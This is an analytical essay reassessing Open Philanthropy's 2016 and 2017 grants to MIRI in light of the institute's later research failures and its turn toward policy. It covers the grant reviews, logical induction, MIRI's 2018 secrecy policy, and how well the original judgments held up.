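# Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI, reassessed after MIRI's changes of strategy

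## What did Open Philanthropy conclude about MIRI in 2016 and 2017?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work in fields from global health to AI safety, gave it $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017. With the first grant, the foundation published an unusually frank account of its doubts about MIRI's research. It made the second largely because one outside researcher thought very highly of that research. In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most results internal by default. It reported in 2020 that its main research program since 2017 had largely failed, and in 2023 it made policy and public communication its priorities. This history provides some evidence about whether the foundation's two judgments were sound, and about how well outside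 review works for judging research grants.

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Open Philanthropy's write-up of the 2016 grant, the institute spent years mainly explaining the problem to others and turned to technical research only in 2013, when it took its present name. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, between the two grants (GiveWell, 2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and says it has helped Tuna and Moskovitz give over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

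### Agent Foundations and logical induction

The work Open Philanthropy reviewed in 2016 belonged to Agent Foundations, MIRI's mathematical agenda on how an idealized reasoner should reason, make decisions and reason about itself. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) defends this kind of work by analogy with chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. Nobody can build that player because the tree is too large, but without the idea of the tree it would be hard to explain why any practical shortcut should work. MIRI wanted a similar idea for general intelligence before anyone built a machine capable of great harm.

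One example is a computer program playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The two copies can't influence each other, but they will make the same move because they run the same code. Standard causal reasoning holds the opponent's move fixed while varying one's own, so both copies defect and do worse than if they had cooperated. A better theory would take into account the logical link between them, but Soares and Fallenstein had no general account of such links that would cover, for example, a second program that runs the same algorithm in a different programming language or does the same thing only 98% of the time.

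Logical induction, a 2016 result, addresses another gap, which is how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. For example, someone who hasn't worked out the 87,653rd digit of π would sensibly give a 10% probability that it is a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow that answer. If the claim is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does, and a statement can't be less probable than something that implies it. An ideal reasoner must therefore already be certain whether the digit is a 7.

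*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces that ideal with a market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner's probability is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. The requirement is, very roughly, that no trader who risks a limited amount and uses an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits. ("Efficient" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.) Suppose the market kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents for successive digits far into π. A trader could sell a share each time for 30 cents and pay out a dollar about one time in ten. The average gain would be 20 cents a share, and the trader's profits would grow without limit. The requirement rules this out, so the price has to settle near 10 cents, provided that no efficient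 method predicts the digits.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable algorithm meets the requirement, and that meeting it implies many other desirable properties. They call the algorithm "ultimately impractical" because it wastes computing resources and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, presented it in MIRI's *New paper* (2016) as a theoretical tool. He thought it had a good chance of opening up new work in decision theory and related fields, and was cautiously optimistic that it would also help with AI alignment.

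### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy's staff had been talking to MIRI for years and still found its work hard to judge. MIRI works outside mainstream academia, its research doesn't always fit a subfield, and few people clearly had the background to assess it. Open Philanthropy therefore asked MIRI to choose five particularly noteworthy papers or results from the previous 18 months. It asked for a selection that favored newer staff, partly to learn whether additional hires would do valuable work and partly to avoid papers that Paul Christiano, one of the reviewers, might have helped write.

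Christiano was one of four technical advisors, along with Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, all AI researchers close to the foundation. Two of them read each of the four written papers. The foundation also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. No external reviewer saw the fifth item, logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the foundation's program officer for AI risk, heard it presented in person. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. At the end of the review, staff and advisors met for a day to compare impressions.

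*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares 2016) reprints an email in which Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, set out what the reviewers would assess. The academics would judge the arguments, the novelty and difficulty of the results, and their significance for understanding reasoning under deductive limits. The plan explicitly excluded from their review the question of whether the results reduced AI risk. That question went to the technical advisors, so the foundation's conclusion about relevance to AI risk rests on a much smaller group than the full list of reviewers suggests.

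Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on Agent Foundations, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research the foundation might support. It called the judgment about potential particularly tentative, because some advisors thought versions of the approach could have significant value if pursued effectively. Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The foundation reported that its advisors considered the total output about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision, and thought the same student would get substantially more done with supervision.

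Parts of the individual reviews are harsher than that summary. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes two external reviews of a paper on learning when feedback arrives after ever longer delays. One reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The other found problems, probably fixable, in the proof of the main theorem. MIRI later posted clarifications. The other poorly reviewed paper was "Inductive Coherence", on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. A reviewer objected that its algorithm takes double-exponential time and that someone who stopped it early probably couldn't tell how close the current answer was to the final one.

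One paper did impress its external reviewer. In it, Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar showed how HOL, a logic that computers use to check proofs, could support reasoning about its own proofs. In principle, this allows proofs about programs that check proofs about other such programs, to any chosen depth. The reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. Two technical advisors read the same paper with AI risk in mind. One rated it about as promising as other safety research. The other thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it "less promising than usual" because they thought future AI systems probably wouldn't reason mainly by proving theorems.

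MIRI described the reviews as generally negative and most of the criticisms as reasonable. Soares agreed that neither "Inductive Coherence" nor the delayed-feedback paper was particularly compelling on its own, but MIRI was interested in how they fitted together. "Inductive Coherence" gave a method that respects logical relations between statements, and the delayed-feedback paper gave one that picks up statistical patterns. The simple versions of the two methods turned out to be incompatible, and the attempt to get both at once led to logical induction. The external reviewers had in effect judged two parts of a result without seeing the whole. One advisor came close to noticing this in the review of "Inductive Coherence", remarking that the difficulty of reconciling MIRI's two notions of good reasoning might lead to something more exciting. Open Philanthropy also recorded that MIRI had predicted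 a lukewarm response. MIRI's complaint seems fair as a criticism of the review as a measure of progress, but it does much less to answer the doubt about relevance.

The advisors agreed that the Agent Foundations work was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within 20 years and came from deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on data. The foundation calls AI "transformative" if it changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

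### Why MIRI still received $500,000

Open Philanthropy also considered a larger grant of about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to close much of MIRI's funding gap and pay for four to six more full-time researchers. It rejected this option mainly because of doubts about Agent Foundations. It saw a case for any amount between nothing and $1.5 million a year, and chose the one that best signaled its attitude. It expected to offer similar amounts to its better academic grantees, though not to the very best. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* dates the award to August 2016.

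Open Philanthropy decided to give MIRI some money partly because it thought its own assessment of the research could be wrong. MIRI had worked on these problems for years when few others did, and Christiano, the advisor who had thought about them longest, tended to be the most optimistic about its work. Apart from the papers, the foundation credited MIRI with an important part in sharpening and publicizing the value alignment problem (how to make an AI system's goals match human interests), which MIRI had written about publicly since at least 2001. The foundation also expected the grant to bring more technical people into a small field. MIRI was starting a second research agenda, closer to mainstream machine learning, which was too new to review. Finally, MIRI's senior staff had spent so much time on the review that the foundation felt it owed them something for taking part.

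Renewal after one year was likely from the start, but the foundation planned a deeper reassessment after two. To renew at that point, it would probably need to see a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for the relevance of Agent Foundations, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or other new benefits, any one of which could be enough.

### Dewey's reasons for doubt

The 2016 write-up gave only conclusions about the research, with details to follow. Dewey, who by then led the foundation's work on technical AI safety, published his own reasoning in July 2017 and warned that colleagues and advisors disputed parts of it. He wrote about the core of Agent Foundations, the attempt to describe reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles.

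Dewey's strongest argument for MIRI's formal research was that advanced AI will have huge effects, and people may be unable to intervene once a system is capable enough. On this argument, designers who lack a satisfying account of how the system should reason will probably make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic. Dewey agreed with much of this but doubted that MIRI's formal theories would give designers the understanding they need.

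For one thing, he found no case in which anyone had used a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to fix or design a real one. The closest precedents were Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction, and AIXI, which extends it to choosing actions. Neither seemed to have any application to working systems. He put the chance that MIRI's theories would apply to early advanced AI at perhaps 25%.

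Dewey also thought that promising work would have attracted more strong advocates among AI researchers. MIRI's isolation from academia might explain their absence, and he believed something like this had happened with MIRI's decision theory. It had won few advocates among philosophers, but the handful he knew to have seriously evaluated it had persuaded him that it was a real advance. He knew of no similar group who had evaluated the AI work and admired it, so he took the lack of interest as evidence against it.

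Dewey's third reason was that researchers might instead train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He was about 75% confident that this kind of work, which drew heavily on Christiano's writing, was more promising than MIRI's. The approach suited existing machine learning and didn't require a perfect model of human wishes, since even a rough model should lead a system to check with people before doing something drastic.

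Dewey put the chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help people build aligned AI at about 20% if little other alignment research took place, and about 10% once he accounted for the other research. Soares replied that MIRI expected basic understanding to help with many kinds of failure at once. He compared early design errors to a 1970s decision about how the C programming language stores text, which still causes security holes. Despite his low estimate, Dewey didn't want to stop the funding, because few others would pay for this work and he thought it would be a mistake to give only a 1% chance that MIRI's view was closer to the truth than his own. But he considered MIRI about the right size already, and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

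### The October 2017 grant

Three months later the foundation raised its support from $500,000 to $1.25 million a year. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* gives two main reasons for renewing and increasing the funding sooner than expected. First, the foundation had by then made several other grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. Second, a machine learning researcher, whom the write-up does not name, had reviewed logical induction very positively. The researcher was interested in AI safety and was considered outstanding by at least one of the foundation's close advisors and by the machine learning community generally. The foundation had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. Dewey had counted the lack of such advocates against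 MIRI, which still had only one.

Open Philanthropy remained skeptical of the value of MIRI's research after the review, given the balance of its technical advisors' opinions and arguments. But it now saw a much more robust case for a narrower claim, that the research "has a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different it was from other work on AI safety. Dewey's 10% is compatible with that claim, because a one-in-ten chance of significant help is nontrivial even though the help will probably never come. The "optimism" of 2017 was about how valuable a success could be and about its chance not being negligible. Open Philanthropy added that it would not generally make such a grant to any lab on the strength of one review. It still gave weight to MIRI's thoughtfulness, shared values, distinctive perspective and past record, which had all been part of the 2016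 case.

The money was general support, which MIRI could spend on any of its work. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* explains that $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what the institute could usefully spend in 2018–2020, and that the grant depended on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere. The yearly sum was still below the $1.5 million the foundation had declined to give in 2016. It's debatable whether the new evidence would have met the standard set for the two-year reassessment. The foundation linked the review mainly to its earlier difficulty in judging technical quality, but in 2016 it had asked for a better case that the research was relevant. It also cited no results from the machine learning agenda.

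### Claims that later events could test

Open Philanthropy committed itself in 2016 to several claims that events could bear out or count against:

- Agent Foundations had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research. This would look wrong if developers of advanced AI came to depend on it, or if the alternatives stalled for lack of it.
- The agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI by about 2036. A direct test needs both the date and the method to come true.
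- MIRI's research might improve, particularly through the machine learning agenda.
- MIRI would probably have further good effects outside its technical research, of a kind hard to predict, and funding it might bring more people into the field.
- MIRI's way of communicating might go on putting mainstream AI researchers off the subject.

Open Philanthropy added two in 2017, one of them borrowed from its reviewer:

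- Logical induction was work of high technical quality. Its later use by other researchers would be some evidence here.
- MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. One big success would go a long way toward vindicating this, while failure would count against it only weakly, because a one-in-ten chance comes to nothing nine times out of ten.

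## What happened to MIRI's research after the grants?

### The 2017 research program

When Open Philanthropy made the larger grant in October 2017, MIRI had already begun shifting effort away from the work the foundation had reviewed. According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (April 2017), its researchers now thought it somewhat more likely that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, would arrive before 2035. They planned to spend the year on new and very preliminary research directions, and to keep that work private until at least late 2017. Soares also forecast fewer public results. On a five-point scale of progress, he had given the area that includes logical induction the top score in both 2015 and 2016, but he expected it to score a two in 2017.

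MIRI (2017) announced in December that it wanted about ten more research staff within two years, mostly software engineers, and planned to pay for them partly with the next $1.25 million from Open Philanthropy. It warned that with experiments "most things tried don't work". Because the grant was general support, MIRI could spend it on a program that no outside reviewer had looked at. Spending then rose much faster than MIRI had planned, even though hiring ran slightly behind the goal. MIRI spent roughly $1.9 million in 2017 and expected to spend $3.5 million in 2019, but MIRI (2019) put that year's spending at around $6 million.

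Soares (2018) gave the first substantial public description of the program that November. The program's most ambitious aim was to find "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" as an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. In gradient descent, a computer measures the error in a network's output and adjusts the network's internal numbers in small steps to reduce it. The method works on a huge range of problems, but nobody designs the resulting reasoning, and people find it hard to work out from the numbers. MIRI wanted an equally general method whose workings people could follow from the start. It didn't expect this method to be faster or easier to use than machine learning.

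Soares listed two other themes. One was finding parts of thinking that people could make transparent without going back to the hand-written rules of early AI. The other was running experiments on alignment problems deeper than the ones researchers had previously tried to set up on a computer.

All of this involved writing software to test the researchers' intuitions, much of it in Haskell. This programming language checks the types of data that each part of a program accepts and returns, and rejects the program if they don't match. That suited MIRI's wish to reason about its code through high-level abstractions. The shift to software also made hiring easier, because MIRI thought good engineers could now help speed up its research. Previously it had only known how to do this with a rather unusual kind of mathematician.

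Agent Foundations continued alongside the new program, and Soares considered the two closely related. Both aimed at what he called deconfusion, which means becoming able to think about a topic without "continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". As a ten-year-old, he had wondered what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of "8 plus infinity equals infinity". At twenty he no longer had that trouble, because he had learned the better concepts that mathematicians had worked out. Soares thought people were still as confused about optimization and alignment as they had been about infinity around 1700.

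He described the new work as attacking the same sort of problem as before "from new angles", and said that anyone who wasn't excited about logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by this either. While working on the new program, he came across a solution to the original version of tiling agents, an Agent Foundations problem about how an AI system can trust the successors it builds. He wrote of the new program that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

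### Why MIRI stopped publishing most of its results

In the same post, Soares announced that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the institute unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety.

One reason was that MIRI thought it was working against a deadline, and that its researchers would reach the important insights sooner if they didn't have to write up their intuitions and defend them to a wide audience.

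Soares also thought that working in public limited what researchers allowed themselves to think. Many worried that an idea about alignment might help someone build more powerful AI, so they avoided ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet worked through. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. The new policy allowed them to develop an idea before deciding whether to release it.

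Soares used two comparisons to explain the risk. Interval arithmetic calculates with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single rounded number, so a program might give the square root of 2 as "between 1.414 and 1.415". This makes results more trustworthy but no faster to compute, and if MIRI's insights were like that, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible. But they might be more like probability theory, which was central to how people discovered machine learning, even though an engineer can build a program that recognizes cats without thinking much about probability. Soares couldn't tell in advance which comparison would fit, and he favored delay, possibly a very long one.

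Finally, Soares didn't think outsiders were missing much. He compared MIRI's research so far to the hundreds of pages of notes Michael Faraday wrote on electricity and magnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. He thought most scientists could reasonably skip the notes and wait for the equations.

These last two reasons are somewhat in tension, since ideas too rough to help other safety researchers seem unlikely to help companies building AI much. Soares answered that nobody could know what an insight might lead to five or ten years later. He also granted that the danger would matter less if deep learning was already close to AGI, because MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence how anyone built it. Given how far deep learning has come since 2018, the secrecy looks less necessary in hindsight by his reasoning, though he said at the time that he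 didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

MIRI expected substantial drawbacks from the policy, with harder recruiting, less outside feedback, and less information for donors. It accepted them because it believed the policy would speed up its research considerably. Abram Demski, who worked on Agent Foundations at MIRI until 2024, came to doubt that. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he wrote that secret research lacks the feedback loops of public research, and his impression was that this slowed the work significantly. He also recalled an assumption at MIRI that "something would happen" if the researchers came up with something good enough, though he never knew quite what. His account is one researcher's impression, but the reports from the closed retreats were also impressions, and nobody did the same research both secretly and publicly to compare.

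### "Largely failed"

The first public sign of trouble came in December 2019, when MIRI's research team was about to reach 20 people. Soares reported "steady progress", but it was slower than he had expected. He felt less confused each week. For example, researchers would notice that order theory, the mathematics of rankings and partial rankings, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. But he was disappointed by how much time had gone into sorting out his own concepts. He had expected exciting results sooner, though he still expected some "reasonably soon".

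A year later Soares had given up on that. In December, MIRI (2020) published a strategy update in which he wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep putting their main efforts there. The project was the unpublished research that had excited Soares most, an attempt to find practical foundations for alignable AI that didn't depend on gradient descent. This matches the first of the three themes from 2018. The rest of the update was also pessimistic about the 2017 program as a whole, though in milder terms. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) described the outcome as "less concrete progress than we expected".

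Soares left open three possible causes:

- MIRI had carried out the work badly.
- The problem was inherently too hard.
- The underlying theory was flawed.

He also said that speed was part of the reason for losing hope. Work that might have succeeded eventually was of little use to MIRI if AGI arrived first.

The program did not end immediately. Many staff, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory behind it and thought someone might rescue the projects by finding out what had gone wrong. Some researchers stayed to try this, others moved to different experiments, and some left MIRI. MIRI's leaders were disappointed in their own program, but they still expected most other groups' approaches to alignment to fail.

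Outsiders can't easily judge how much the program achieved because so little of it became public. In the comments on a fundraising post by MIRI (2025), one MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, said a "research push of 2020/2021" was absolutely the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The employee described an ambitious project with many people working on a speculative idea, which fits the 2017 program, although the dates don't quite match.

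### What the failure covered

Open Philanthropy's 2016 review covered papers and results from Agent Foundations, and the enthusiastic reviewer of 2017 had read about logical induction. Neither assessment covered the program that "largely failed", which was a different one with different methods. So MIRI's admission doesn't directly confirm the 2016 skeptics' views or refute the 2017 reviewer's.

Research that grew out of Agent Foundations continued, and in its December 2020 update MIRI named two pieces as its most interesting public research of the year. One was the theory of Cartesian frames, by Scott Garrabrant, who was also lead author on the logical induction paper. Standard models of decision-making start with an agent, an environment and a fixed channel between them. Garrabrant started instead with a table. Each row is something the agent might do, each column is a way the rest of the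 world might be, and each cell gives the resulting outcome. If the agent is deciding whether to carry an umbrella, the table has two rows (carry it or don't), two columns (rain or no rain) and four possible outcomes.

The theory starts there because people can draw up more than one table for the same situation. Two people rowing a boat can count as one agent, with a row for each combination of their strokes. Or one rower can count as the agent, with the other's strokes in the columns along with the wind and the current. The line between agent and environment therefore depends on how one describes the situation, and researchers can use the theory to define precisely what it means for one agent to be part of another. This matters for an AI system that may contain several processes working toward different goals.

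Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with a reasoner that is too small to model the whole world it lives in. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner starts with a list of complete hypotheses about the world and shifts its confidence among them as evidence comes in. The usual guarantees that it will learn well assume the true hypothesis is on the list, but it won't be if the reasoner is a machine in a world far more complicated than itself. Kosoy and Appel therefore allow hypotheses that describe only part of the world, for example that it never rains on even-numbered days, with odd-numbered days left open. Each such hypothesis corresponds to a set of probability distributions, and the reasoner picks the action with the best worst-case expected result across that set. MIRI was interested because the approach seemed to apply to many problems, including decision theory and reasoning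 about oneself.

These results show that Agent Foundations was still producing new theory after the 2017 program had stalled, but not how well it was going overall, because MIRI also kept most of its other research private and warned that the public part was not representative.

The 2017 program was also related to Agent Foundations. Soares said in 2018 that the two addressed the same sort of problem, and his remark about logical induction implies that the 2016 skeptics would probably have doubted the new work too. If the theory behind the 2017 program was flawed, its failure could count against the shared idea that researchers should first build a principled understanding of intelligence from the ground up, but if MIRI simply carried out the work badly, the failure has almost no bearing on Agent Foundations. Soares didn't know which it was, so the failure seems to be weak evidence against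 the shared approach.

### From research to public warning

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan. In 2020 it had considered hosting many different approaches, committing to an entirely new one, or pursuing ideas from the 2017 program in another form. It continued to support a range of smaller projects, including both of its old programs, but found nothing that its leaders thought deserved the whole institute's effort. Spending fell to $5.4 million in 2022, its lowest level between 2019 and 2023 (MIRI, 2024).

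MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 and announced the change in January 2024. Its three objectives were now an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, public communication in support of that agreement, and research, which would probably rank below the other two. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the institute had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop. According to MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some staff had expected, which made those staff more pessimistic. The public and policymakers had also been more receptive to talk of extinction than MIRI had predicted.

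This almost exactly reversed MIRI's position in 2018, when Soares wrote that MIRI was "simply and only" trying to make research progress, that plenty of others were doing outreach, and that outreach wasn't where MIRI had an advantage.

MIRI stopped supporting Agent Foundations soon afterwards. MIRI (2024) announced in June that Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered changing the team's focus, or letting it operate independently under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own restricted funding, but decided against both. They still praised the work, calling some of it "stellar". In the LessWrong discussion of *MIRI updates* (2024), a MIRI staff member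 added that the leadership didn't have enough hope in Agent Foundations to keep supporting it, though the staff member personally thought it was good on balance that it existed.

MIRI eventually gave up on the research that Open Philanthropy had reviewed, three and a half years after the "largely failed" statement and for a somewhat different reason. It said the work would probably come too late, not that the results were poor or the theory wrong.

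The researchers mostly continued their work elsewhere, with less secure funding. Demski planned to keep working on tiling agents and set up a page where supporters could pay him directly. AFFINE, a new organization for the field, applied for funding on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but received relatively little. Kosoy, by contrast, now works with a group called CoRAL, which has funding until about the end of 2027, according to ALTER (2026), an Israeli organization that works mainly on AI policy.

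### The book, the governance team and the money

MIRI's best-known product since then is a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. They argue that building superintelligent AI with anything like current techniques and understanding would kill everyone on Earth. The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI (2025) reported in December that journalists had split between calling it a must-read and dismissing it, and that several members of Congress said it had influenced their thinking. MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence.

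A technical governance team works on what a halt would involve. It has drafted an international agreement and studied how countries could check each other's compliance with such an agreement. A summary by MIRI (2026) describes three tasks these checks would involve: tracking where AI chips are, making sure nobody uses them for large training runs, and testing what existing models can do. The communications team had grown from 5 people to 13 by March 2026. In June, MIRI announced AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary service. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) explains that the service covers jobs and privacy as well as extinction in the hope of reaching people who don't already share MIRI's worries.

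MIRI still supports a small amount of its own technical alignment research. Its median budget for 2026 was about $8 million. The largest share, $3.2 million, was for outreach, and $2.3 million was for "research", a heading that also covers most of the governance work.

For a while it wasn't clear who would fund this work. MIRI spent about $7.1 million in 2025 and expected to end the year with $10 million in reserve, $6 million short of its target of two years' spending. To close the gap, it held its first fundraiser since 2019 and raised $3.4 million, including a $1.6 million matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports two further gifts in early 2026: $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz's gift was more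 than twice the 2016 and 2017 grants combined. Together, the fundraiser and the two gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves, and MIRI planned to hire with more confidence and take on more ambitious projects.

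## Did events bear out the 2016 skepticism or the 2017 optimism?

Ten years after the first grant, the skeptics of 2016 look mostly right about the relevance of MIRI's research. The 2017 claim also holds up, but mainly because it was so modest that failure would hardly disprove it. Both conclusions are inferences. Former Open Philanthropy staff argued publicly about the foundation's early AI strategy in December 2025, but they didn't assess the MIRI grants.

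### Relevance

In 2016 Open Philanthropy's advisors thought Agent Foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. The deep learning part of that condition looks close to settled. The strongest AI systems of late 2026 are very large neural networks, and MIRI's own search for an alternative to gradient descent produced little.

AI hasn't yet changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did, so the date of transformative AI is still open, but 2036 looks far more plausible than it used to. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director in 2016, wrote in 2021 that the chance of transformative AI by 2036 was at least 10%. In December 2025, in the LessWrong discussion of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he put it above 50% by about 2031. Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, gave a later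 median of around 2045, using a demanding definition that requires AI to be able to make the world economy grow about ten times faster.

Nothing public suggests that the companies building these systems depend on Agent Foundations. They rely heavily on training models with examples and feedback, which is close to the approach Dewey found more promising in 2017. MIRI's leaders also stopped supporting the Agent Foundations team because they expected significant results to come too late, which is roughly what the advisors had worried about.

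In 2016, Open Philanthropy said MIRI's agenda had little potential compared with other research it might fund. The best reply on MIRI's behalf is that wide use of that other research doesn't show it will work on much more capable systems. MIRI was worried about smarter-than-human AI, and nobody can fully test the alternatives on such systems before they exist. If the alternatives fail, people may wish they had a deeper theory, though that wouldn't show that Agent Foundations could have supplied one in time. The advisors' skepticism still seems better supported than the 2017 optimism.

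### Progress and the later use of logical induction

The evidence on progress is more favorable to MIRI. In 2016, MIRI told Open Philanthropy that logical induction was more impressive than its older work. Open Philanthropy replied, in effect, that it couldn't tell until the result had been written up and its reviewers had read it properly. So Open Philanthropy reached its verdict of "relatively limited progress" without a full reading of what MIRI considered its best result.

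Logical induction has had some follow-up since then. A shorter version of the original paper appeared in 2017 at TARK, an academic conference on reasoning about knowledge and rationality. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, applies a closely related idea to decisions rather than beliefs. It considers an agent that faces a series of choices and can't work out all the relevant mathematics, for example when it has to bet on remote digits of π. Many simple strategies each recommend a choice and predict its reward. The agent has to keep testing the strategies and follow the ones that deliver the rewards they predict. The paper proves that such an agent learns to value a bet on effectively random digits at its average payoff, and works out what can happen when several such agents play games against each other. Demski was at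 MIRI at the time, but Oesterheld and Conitzer were at Carnegie Mellon University, so interest in this kind of work extended beyond MIRI.

This is still theory that other theorists have built on. It at least modestly supports the 2017 reviewer's view of the work's technical quality, but doesn't show that the work makes any real AI system safer. One of the 2016 advisors had suggested a similar gap between quality and usefulness when rating the HOL paper impressive but unpromising.

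MIRI may itself have discouraged people from following up on its work. A researcher whom MIRI used to pay argues that when it more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that every approach of this kind was doomed. The researcher says MIRI's extreme pessimism also sapped motivation, because people reasoned that if MIRI was right then nothing would help, so they might as well assume it was wrong and work on something else. The researcher thinks any serious approach to alignment needs a mathematical understanding of agents, which is the broad aim of Agent Foundations. In the researcher's view, MIRI made important progress but could have made much more.

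The inference people drew does look like a mistake, since the program that "largely failed" was not Agent Foundations. To the extent that MIRI's pessimism kept people away, the small amount of later work is weaker evidence about the value of the ideas. But it's hard to know how many people it kept away, and the researcher making the argument has a stake in the field. The same researcher also concedes a good deal to the 2016 reviewers, saying that MIRI paid too little attention to learning theory, complexity theory and control theory, and had a "not invented here" attitude that the reviews had already pointed out.

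### What the failure of a long shot can show

Open Philanthropy claimed in 2017 that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. The claim covered MIRI's research in general, so the program that largely failed counts against it, though how much is an open question.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a skeptic gives MIRI a 1% chance of a major success and an optimist gives it 10%. A third person thinks the two are equally likely to be right, and then MIRI fails. Failure was 1.1 times as likely on the skeptic's view (99%) as on the optimist's (90%), so the third person's odds should move from even to about 52:48 in the skeptic's favor. A major success would have moved them to about 91:9 in the optimist's favor, because the optimist considered it ten times as likely as the skeptic did. It would take about 24 independent failures in a row to move the odds that far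 toward the skeptic.

This is why one failure can't show that a grant was a mistake if it was made as part of hits-based giving, in which a funder backs many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few succeed hugely. The real disagreement may also have been narrower than in the example. Dewey, whose doubts about MIRI were the most detailed, put the chance that its theory would help significantly at about 10%, the same as the imaginary optimist did.

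Some other kinds of evidence would tell a funder more:

- **Many similar grants.** If a funder made 100 independent grants like this one, the optimist would expect about ten major successes and the skeptic about one. A complete lack of successes would have a 37% chance on the skeptic's view, but only about 1 in 38,000 on the optimist's.
- **Earlier signs of success.** Suppose the optimist had also given a 50% chance that AI developers would be using some of MIRI's ideas by now, and the skeptic 10%. If no developer uses them, even odds move to 64:36, a much bigger shift than the one from failure alone.
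- **The cause of the failure.** A clear demonstration that the underlying theory was wrong would lower the chances of related work as well. Soares couldn't say in 2020 whether this was what had happened.

Further funding from Open Philanthropy isn't much evidence either way. In February 2019, the foundation awarded MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), but this was almost two years before MIRI reported the failure.

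The 2017 claim still stands, but that counts for little. A funder could make the same claim about a great many research projects, and in almost every case it would still stand if the project failed. The claim would have been better if the foundation had listed what it expected to see by, say, 2020.

### Communication and unforeseen effects

Two of Open Philanthropy's 2016 claims had little to do with research. It thought MIRI's "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" manner might do further harm, and believed that some mainstream AI researchers had already avoided safety work for fear of being associated with MIRI. It also thought MIRI might do good in ways nobody could foresee. MIRI had already inspired or helped a number of other researchers, and had given substantial early support to two organizations that Open Philanthropy later funded, the Center for Applied Rationality and SPARC.

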